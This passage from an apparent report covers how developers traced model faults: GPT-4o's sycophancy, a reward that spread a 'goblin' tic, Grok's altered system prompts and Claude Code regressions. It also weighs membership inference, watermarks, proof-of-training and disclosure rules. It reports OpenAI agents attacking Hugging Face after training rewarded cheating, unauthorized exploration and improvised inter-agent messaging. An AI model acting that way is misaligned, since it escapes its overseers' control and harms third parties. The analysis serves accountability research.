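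Comparing the lists of intended and used datasets is enough to find one that was mistakenly left out of training. Attribution is a poor tool for this because the usual methods rank only examples the model learned from. An investigator could score the missing dataset as a hypothetical addition, but only after noticing that it was missing.

### When the cause is a reward

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a fuller "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

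The rollback is good evidence that the cause lay somewhere in the update, but it can't show which change or combination of changes was responsible. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models, and OpenAI already had two of them, the old version and the new one. OpenAI mentions other changes as well, and testing every combination of six would take 64 models. In practice, a developer would probably start by removing the most likely cause, but that can mislead too. If the flattery appeared only when three changes were combined, removing any one of them would stop it and make that change look like the sole cause.

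OpenAI had compared the old and new versions before launch, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model, though some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and now says this was the wrong decision.

The goblin investigation went further into the training process. In November 2025, after complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch. This didn't seem alarming. When the word became more common still with GPT-5.4, staff found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Per response, that is about

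(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could partly explain the habit. But the habit was growing with each release, so OpenAI suspected training. It compared answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. As mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

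This is a convincing account of how the reward could have spread the habit, but answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have responded to those. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the otherwise identical answers again, but it reports no such test.

Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This removed a system prompt from ChatGPT, but GPT-5.4 itself had already learned from the reward. OpenAI also removed the reward from later training and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage the habit.

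OpenAI found many examples containing the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which models produce the words, those outputs become training examples, and the next model uses the words more. Training-data attribution might well have identified these examples, but not the reward that an earlier model had received.

OpenAI also names rewards as a cause in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026 about its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The company says that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. One agent, for example, had to recreate a hidden program and earned its reward by copying the original. Training had also rewarded models for exploring and exploiting their surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. OpenAI believes that a third habit, improvising ways to communicate with other agents,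 generalized from the models' training in collaborating through an official tool.

The evidence comes from searches through the models' reasoning and outputs in past runs. Cheating and unauthorized exploration became more common over the training runs that OpenAI examined. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. Rewards that reinforced these habits could explain the increases, but models also become more skilled during training, and a more skilled model will find more loopholes. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with the known loopholes closed. Its discussion of the training causes reports no such experiment.

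OpenAI did test a factor outside training, the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. In preliminary experiments, using them could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation more than 100-fold.

### Why comparing versions worked better than attribution scores

In the five investigations in the table, developers compared versions of a model or product, looked at what had changed, and searched for distinctive words. None of the investigations appears to have relied on attribution scores. If one change in a recorded series of 128 introduced a fault, engineers can find that change in seven tests by repeatedly halving the series, much as OLMoTrace searches its sorted list.

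The method works best when one change is responsible, when engineers can undo that change separately, and when a test reliably detects the fault. The first condition did not hold at Anthropic, which had three bugs at once, or at OpenAI, where a combination of changes was responsible. A later case at Anthropic suggests that detecting the fault reliably is probably the most common difficulty.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's own tests and internal use didn't reproduce the problems at first, but it eventually traced them to three product changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the earliest to March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Anthropic then introduced a caching bug on March 26 and added a system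 prompt line meant to shorten answers on April 16. It had started investigating in early March, and had fixed or reversed all three changes by April 20.

InfoQ (2026) adds that many staff used different versions of the tool from the public one, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality from the prompt changes. Such a drop is hard to see. Suppose the tool's success rate falls from 80 to 77 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, engineers would need about

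(2.8 / 0.03)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 2,900

separate tasks for each version. They could manage with fewer by giving both versions the same tasks, but a few dozen wouldn't be enough.

Testing whether a reward or dataset caused a fault also requires retraining, which may be why the evidence that the rewards and transcripts caused faults in these cases is weaker than the evidence for the software changes. Retraining takes time, and OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it understood the fault in earlier models.

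The developers succeeded without attribution, but most of these faults began at a fairly clear time, and several came with an unusual word or name that a program could search for. A gradual decline in a model's Pashto translation would come with neither clue. Attribution to groups of training data might then help a developer avoid several failed retraining runs, but these accounts provide no example of that.

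### Could an outsider have found the cause?

Outsiders found the cause of one fault before the developer explained it, without needing access to training data. In February 2025, X users read Grok's openly available system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

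In May, Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review but, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, didn't disclose how the model had been changed. Some of Grok's own replies attributed the behavior to a system prompt that told it to accept the claims. That explanation may have been right, but chatbots can also make up instructions they were never given.

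After the July incident, xAI published Grok's new system prompt. Publishing the prompt helps only if it is everything the model receives. Another piece of code had unexpectedly added the July instructions, so a reader who checked the intended prompt might have found nothing wrong.

Outsiders could trace the goblin mentions only part of the way to their cause. On April 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the researcher Ethan Mollick commented on the goblin instruction in a system prompt, guessing that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). Users could also have compared the Nerdy personality with the others while it was available. But they couldn't have found the reward that favored creature words without OpenAI's training outputs and scores.

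Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI admits that its release notes said too little about what it had changed. Anyone could download the Jones Foods transcripts and guess that Claude Opus 4 had learned from them, but only Anthropic could check the model's pretraining data.

Stella Laurenzo carried out the most thorough outside investigation, analyzing 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim, but the symptoms match closely. An outsider might have narrowed the search further by giving the same tasks to the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, which the product changes hadn't affected. If the results were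 normal, the fault was in Claude Code rather than the models.

Outside investigations can also be too narrow to cover a fault's cause. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI blames training that took place before that week, so its explanation of the training causes rests on its own review.

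### The investigations nobody publishes

Developers choose which investigations to describe publicly, and they have less reason to publish one that found nothing. Most of these accounts also followed complaints that were hard to ignore. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but did so in this case because of the scope and complexity of the problems.

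Developers can badly distort the record by publishing their successes more often than their failures. Suppose they investigate 100 faults and find the cause of 20. If they publish half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures, readers see ten solved cases and four unsolved ones, and would think the success rate is 71 percent instead of 20 percent.

The published cases show that developers can sometimes trace a fault to its cause, but nobody outside the companies knows how often they succeed. Calling these cases successes somewhat overstates the evidence, since OpenAI offered only an early assessment of GPT-4o and Anthropic reversed a change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug there.

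The causes that developers name also deserve some suspicion, because it is more comfortable for a company to blame a rogue employee or an old piece of code than a flaw in how it trains all its models. Such explanations may still be true, and OpenAI did blame its own training rewards. But once a developer has fixed one plausible cause and the complaints have stopped, it has little commercial reason to look for a second.

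## Can an outsider verify a developer's training record?

OpenAI and Anthropic explained faults in their models using records that outsiders haven't seen. Such a record may be incomplete because a crawler picked up pages that nobody listed. It may be mistaken, as when pirated books circulate under an MIT license. Or the developer may have falsified it to hide data it had no right to use. Outsiders can't tell which of these applies from the finished model, because its weights are billions of numbers with no sources attached. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) criticized developers' tendency to make general and unverifiable claims about their data in model cards, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

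How much an outsider can check depends on access. Anyone can test a public model's outputs. A customer may also have the model's files, and an inspector might see the checkpoints and training data.

### Was this text in the training data?

Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a particular text was in the data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested this method on classifiers from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, with data that included hospital discharge records.

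Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them, so stronger tests use reference models. The tester trains many models like the target, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out how well one of the strongest methods could do.

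The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models made one pass through their data, with 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule for efficient training), the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently placed in one model's training data, 287 weren't there. That result comes from an experiment in which half of all the candidate texts were in the data. If only one candidate in 100 were, the odds that an accusation was correct would be about

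(713 / 287) × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.025,

or 40 false accusations for every correct one. The verdict on many texts could also flip with the random seed. And an outsider couldn't run this test on a frontier model, because it took 128 reference models per attack.

Repetition makes texts easier to detect. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the AUC for membership inference rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference is much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones.

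Some tests appear to work better than they do because the texts used in training differ in other ways from the texts that weren't. If the tester compares articles from before a model's cutoff date with later ones, the test may succeed by recognizing dates and topics. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case from speech recordings. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.938 on one dataset, but a program that used only the sound of the recordings, and not the model, reached 0.998.

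Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that no improvement to these attacks can make them proof that a model trained on a given text. A judge needs to know how often the test would flag a model that had never trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires training such models, which an outsider cannot do without knowing the rest of the data and the developer's methods. Comparing the text with other texts is a poor substitute. If a developer removed every Harry Potter book from its corpus, the model would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an invented one, because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles.

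Near-copies also cause problems for membership inference tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data, which gives an accused developer an easy way to discredit the auditor in court. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a lightly edited copy may no longer match the original but still contain the same sensitive information. This matters less to an investigator tracing where a model learned an obsolete specification, since any version of the manual would be a useful lead, than to a novelist suing over her own book, who needs a more exact answer.

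Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, combining many weak signals. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles, each with an unpublished draft, and training on an article raises the chance that the model scores it above its draft from 50 to 52 percent. A model trained on all the articles should score about 5,200 of them above their drafts. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the result would be four standard deviations above chance.

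This test can give a false positive because finished articles are usually better written than drafts, and other websites quote them. If better writing alone makes a model score the finished article above the draft 52 percent of the time, the publisher will get the same impressive result from a model that was not trained on its articles. Testing more articles only makes the false result look more certain.

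Outsiders may also lack the access they need. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) relies on a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, that can see the probabilities behind the model's answers. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only the answers, but it can fail if the developer used fewer than half of the samples.

### Markers that somebody planted in advance

A publisher can get much better evidence by preparing for the test before it releases the text. In the simplest version, it draws one random string from a list of N possible strings and hides it in its web pages. Later it asks how probable the model finds each string on the list. If the real one ranks among the k most probable, the chance of a false accusation is at most

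k / N.

If a publisher draws one string at random from a list of a million and includes it in its text, a model that never trained on the string has a 0.5 percent chance of ranking it in the top 5,000. Zhang and colleagues show that this calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data or methods, but it assumes that the draw was random and that nobody copied the string elsewhere. To prepare for doubts about the draw, the publisher could deposit the list and a sealed copy of its choice with a notary.

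*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) applies this idea to collections of documents. Getting the model to memorize the marker is difficult. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues hid invented sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Existing tests couldn't detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. Detection reached an AUC of 0.75 for longer sequences repeated many more times, which is encouraging but far from proof that a model was trained on any one trap.

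A developer that removes duplicate text may also remove traps that rely on repetition. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) therefore proposes planting invented facts that read like ordinary text. A publisher might describe an imaginary lighthouse in several articles and later ask the model who built it. This method works after post-training and without access to the model's probabilities, but it requires publishing falsehoods that people may believe.

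Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a statistical watermark, a slight preference for certain words that a model can learn from its training text. They cite work that detected the watermark when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried it. That is a realistic share of a small fine-tuning set, but 5 percent of a 6-trillion-token corpus would be 300 billion tokens. The second is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model recite a long, distinctive passage.

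Failure to extract a passage from a model is very weak evidence that the passage wasn't in its training data. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data. Extracting even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

All of these methods start from a text that somebody already suspects was used in training. They can catch a developer that falsely denies using a marked document, but they can't show that a developer's list of sources is complete.

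### Which model did this one come from?

A record may also conceal that a developer built its model from somebody else's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by comparing the models' outputs. The tester gives the suspected parent and child the same varied prompts and counts how often their answers match. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester compares this count with how often the parent agrees with several control models. The method works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. It could give the wrong result if none of the controls resembles the suspected child in other respects, such as its training data.

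A tester who has the weights of both models can do better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The basic test gives exact p-values regardless of the models' training data. A second version doesn't guarantee exact p-values but still works when someone has deliberately disguised a copied model. It can also match individual parts of models, and it identified which parts Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

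A third option, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), is for the original developer to use the order of its model's training data to test whether another model, or even a text, derives from that model. The developer could let others verify the result by disclosing part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. The drawback is that the tests need either a lot of text from the suspected model or several retrained models.

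A model that starts from its own random weights and learns from another model's answers should count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' test. The test therefore can't solve the "hidden heritage" problem that Chae and colleagues described, in which a model inherits traits through synthetic training data.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A customer with the model's files can at least check that they are the right ones by comparing hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

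A developer can also commit to a whole corpus without showing it to anyone. It hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. If it publishes that final hash, it can't quietly change the corpus later. To prove that one document is in a corpus of 1.26 billion, it has to reveal only that document and about 31 hashes.

A digital signature identifies who made a record. The developer signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing claims about a model's data, code, software environment, settings, chips and training times. The proposal uses in-toto, a format for statements about how software was made, and Sigstore, a signing service. Each statement includes the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

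A bill of materials puts such information into a standard list that programs can read. The two main formats for software are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation. Both now cover models and datasets. In CycloneDX, part of the list for an imaginary translation model could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "field-translator",
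  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8c1f...e07a" }],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "novels-v3" }]
    }
  }
},
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "novels-v3",
  "name": "Novels, version 3",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51d9...b3c4" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
}
```

Suppose the developer signs this list, and "Novels, version 3" is really the Books3 collection under a new name. Both hashes match their files and the signature is valid, but the listed license is false. The developer may also have trained the model on another dataset and left it out. The signature proves that someone with the developer's key recorded these claims and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't prove that they are true.

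A signed record is still worth having. After an incident, a dated signature makes it much harder for a developer to rewrite its account of what it knew. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature also shows who made it.

### Re-running parts of the training

Checking the claim that certain data produced a model requires comparing the data with the training itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an early scheme called proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over a series of checkpoints and identifies the data used between them, and the verifier repeats some of the training steps.

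That scheme protects only against cheats who use less computing power than the real training run did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, a check meant to work even against a developer with plenty of computing power. The developer gives the verifier a transcript with the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier checks it in three ways.

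The first check concerns the order of the data. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Choi and colleagues make the developer derive both from a seed that depends on the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and r is a random number that lets the developer do several runs on the same data. Without this rule, a developer could train in secret and then construct a false dataset that leads to the same weights. With it, changing one letter of one document changes the whole order, and the checkpoints no longer fit.

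The second check is to re-run a segment of training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of small differences in how chips calculate, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

Re-running is expensive, so the third check looks for recent memorization. For an example d, the verifier calculates

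M(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorization of a piece of training data is, on average, highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then fades. A checkpoint invented by the developer lacks this peak. Checking 1 percent of the examples, together with the data order, adds about 1.3 percent to the computation used in the original run. Any re-running requires further computation.

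They tried various kinds of cheating on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

| What the developer does | How the verifier can detect it |
|---|---|
| Joins the checkpoints of two runs to hide the data from the start of the second | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the data before the jump |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints show no recent memorization |
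| Claims data that the model never trained on | Too few of the claimed examples show memorization |
| Trains on extra data and doesn't report it | The weights change more than usual, and a re-run ends at different weights |

The last kind of cheating is the hardest to catch, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about. If a share c of the segments contains hidden data and the verifier re-runs r segments at random, the chance of choosing at least one of them is about

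1 − (1 − c)ʳ.

If a developer hid data in 30 percent of the training segments, re-running ten segments at random would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one that contains hidden data. If the data were in only one segment out of 1,000, the chance would be 1 percent. Only a large addition would make that segment stand out, and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would easily fit into one segment.

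Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors that involve very little data. It can also miss small edits to the weights, and a developer might hide an unusual jump by training at a lower learning rate than it reports. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers shape a frontier model's behavior, because the data doesn't exist in advance and so can't determine the seed.

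The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest running the verification on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Anyone can download Olmo 3's data and intermediate checkpoints, so secrecy is not an obstacle for that model. Re-running 1 percent of its training would cost about $27,500 at the prices given by Ettinger and colleagues.

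### Signed logs, trusted chips and mathematical proofs

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's machines produce the evidence during training. After every update, a program reduces the weights to a short fingerprint and hashes it together with the data for that update. It adds the result to a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. The program also re-runs a random 1 percent of the updates. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, these steps slowed training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent.

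An outsider can then check the chain without seeing the developer's methods, and ask whether a certain text was in the data. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system detected added data much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' memorization test did. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a small finished model without changing its fingerprint, but couldn't change its behavior much without the system detecting the change.

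The tests spread the hidden data evenly over the training run. If only the re-runs can expose this data, the chance of discovery is 92 percent when it appears in 250 different updates and 1 percent when it appears in only one. Whether a backdoor would last after a single update is a separate question.

The system's main weakness is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge its behavior or alter it undetected. This may be enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models. A government that suspects a company of lying shouldn't rely on it, because the company has plenty of time to study the program on machines it controls.

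Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip and the chip's owner can't read. The chip hashes each program it loads and signs the hash with that key, so an outsider can verify which code ran. The training program can add the hashes of its data and starting weights to the signed statement. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions using trusted hardware to produce "property cards", verifiable statements about models and data, when mathematical proofs would take too much computation.

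Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, call trusted hardware fast but note that users have to trust the manufacturer and its design. *ZKPROV* (2025) says this hardware remains vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or power use. Choi and colleagues hoped that verification could help countries check each other's claims about military AI, but a country may not accept a signature from a chip that its rival designed.

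Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A developer could train a model on undeclared data elsewhere and load the result as its "starting weights". The verifier therefore needs an unbroken series of signed statements going back to the initial random weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, which work like the hashes above, and then proves mathematically that it ran a calculation on them correctly, without revealing either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that it trained the committed model on the committed data. Auditors can later request calculations on the data or the model, such as a search for a copyrighted text.

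Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is very slow. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of LoRA fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, proving Olmo 3's eight weeks of training would take about 150 years on the same number of chips.

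*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving how a model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses test texts, so it can't prepare the model for them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. For a 512-token text, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

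A ministry could use this to confirm that the model it bought is the one that passed a safety test, but it would learn almost nothing about the training data. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could ask for the model's loss on a single text and treat a low value as a sign that the model memorized it. The proof would rule out a false loss figure, but membership inference would still produce errors.

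## What must developers disclose to defense buyers and regulators?

A buyer can check only the records it receives, and US defense policy now gives developers a stronger reason to deliver new models quickly than to include records with them.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy memorandum. It directs the Department of Defense, which the administration prefers to call the Department of War, to put the latest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and it lists testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". The memorandum says the Department must accept that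 the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Parts of the memorandum would help an investigator. Each of its seven flagship projects has a single accountable leader, which makes it easier to trace who decided what. The military departments had 30 days to hand over current catalogs of their data. Program managers must also obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its own components to a system. But these records cover the Department's own data and the connections between components, so they don't show how a developer trained the model inside the system.

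### Do the 2020 principles still apply?

The traceability requirements probably still apply, though the evidence is indirect. The January memorandum does not mention or cancel them. It requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could change what "traceable" requires without a formal repeal. Its passage on "Responsible AI" is about ideological tuning and developers' restrictions on military use.

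The best evidence since then is an October 14 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ethical principles, and six tenets for putting them into practice, as adopted policy. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to fix the staffing of its responsible-AI division and to charter the related council. It would have had little reason to agree if it had dropped the policy.

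The tenets come from the 2021 memorandum that reaffirmed the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memorandum doesn't have the status of a formal Department instruction. The Barrier Removal Board could therefore presumably waive a documentation requirement that rests on the principles alone.

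The Pentagon has been slow to carry out its own plans. Its 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway lists 64 efforts, and GAO found 29 incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The working council, where different parts of the Department share information, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The count of 29 treats every effort alike, so it is a better measure of follow-through than of how well the Department documents its models.

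GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 AI projects. Most reported at least first steps toward following the tenets, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 selected projects can't give a reliable rate for the rest. But if nobody has decided whether to monitor a system, its logging requirements are also undecided, and missing logs are hard to recreate after an incident.

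### What federal buyers can request

The most detailed federal rules on what a seller of language models must disclose are meant to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, which is a different purpose from that of the principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04, sets out these rules and requires models to meet both standards. Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued the memorandum to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI".

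Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for an acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way to report bad outputs, and "model, system, and/or data cards". The memorandum notes that few sellers produce all three types of card. A seller could apparently meet the card requirement with a system card that contains almost no information about training data.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. The list of examples includes

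- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect how factual the outputs are;
- system prompts, especially on how the model should respond when information is incomplete;
- the types of output that filters block;
- any training outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules;
- the results and methods of tests for bias;
- changes by a reseller, such as fine-tuning or extra filters.

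Several of these items would help in an investigation. An engineer should check the system prompt and the reseller's changes first, because they are the easiest causes to test. But the list omits mixture weights, filter versions, checkpoints and rewards, and the memorandum says that extra requests should focus on actions "directly relevant to the Principles". A buyer who wants to know why a model misreads Pashto can argue that this concerns truthfulness, and the memorandum says that comparing performance across languages will sometimes be necessary. A request for the reward that taught a model to talk about goblins would be harder to justify.

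An agency may ask about features that make a model cite its sources or "otherwise provide visibility into the provenance of the model's outputs". A cited web page can help a user check a claim, but, as with OLMoTrace's matches, a relevant document isn't necessarily the reason the model gave its answer.

M-26-04 also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sellers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must modify existing contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget renews it.

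The Pentagon turned these rules into contract language on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures a purchase needs, wording that tells bidders what to submit, and contract clauses. Defense Department components can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it may deter smaller contractors.

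The clauses give the buyer some leverage after a fault. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. Compliance is a material term, so the Department has grounds to act against a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Three weeks would have been enough for OpenAI to explain GPT-4o's flattery and for xAI to explain Grok's posts, but not for Anthropic to explain its overlapping infrastructure bugs, let alone for anyone to explain the goblins. A contractor can also correct an output with a new filter without finding the cause.

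### The exception for national security systems

M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for them "to the extent practicable". Federal law defines these as including systems involved in intelligence, command and control of forces, or weapons, but not routine administrative software such as payroll. The memo therefore covers a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about pay, but not a model that helps select targets.

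For exempt systems, a footnote refers agencies to other policies, including the Responsible AI Pathway, the plan with 29 unfinished efforts. The Pentagon's templates may go further than M-26-04, but The Vanguard USA notes that Harper's report doesn't cover how they treat national security systems. Unless the templates go further for those systems, the clearest right to request records applies to the systems where an unexplained fault would usually do less harm.

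The Department does ask for provenance records in software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* says that when AI helps write or test code, teams must record which models, versions and datasets they used. GitLab sells software that keeps such records, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the instruction. Even on that reading, the team using the model has to keep the record, and the model's version number doesn't show how its developer trained it.

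### What Europe and California require

Civilian law requires more disclosure about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can request. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about the training data for generative AI systems that Californians can use.

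| Field | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Regulators, on request | Anyone |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; licensed and other private data mostly in general terms | Type and provenance of the data, and how the developer obtained and selected it | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Websites | Crawlers, crawl period, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | No separate entry | No separate entry |
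| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, scope and main characteristics | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Rights and personal data | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs; use of customers' data | No separate entry | Whether the data includes protected works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
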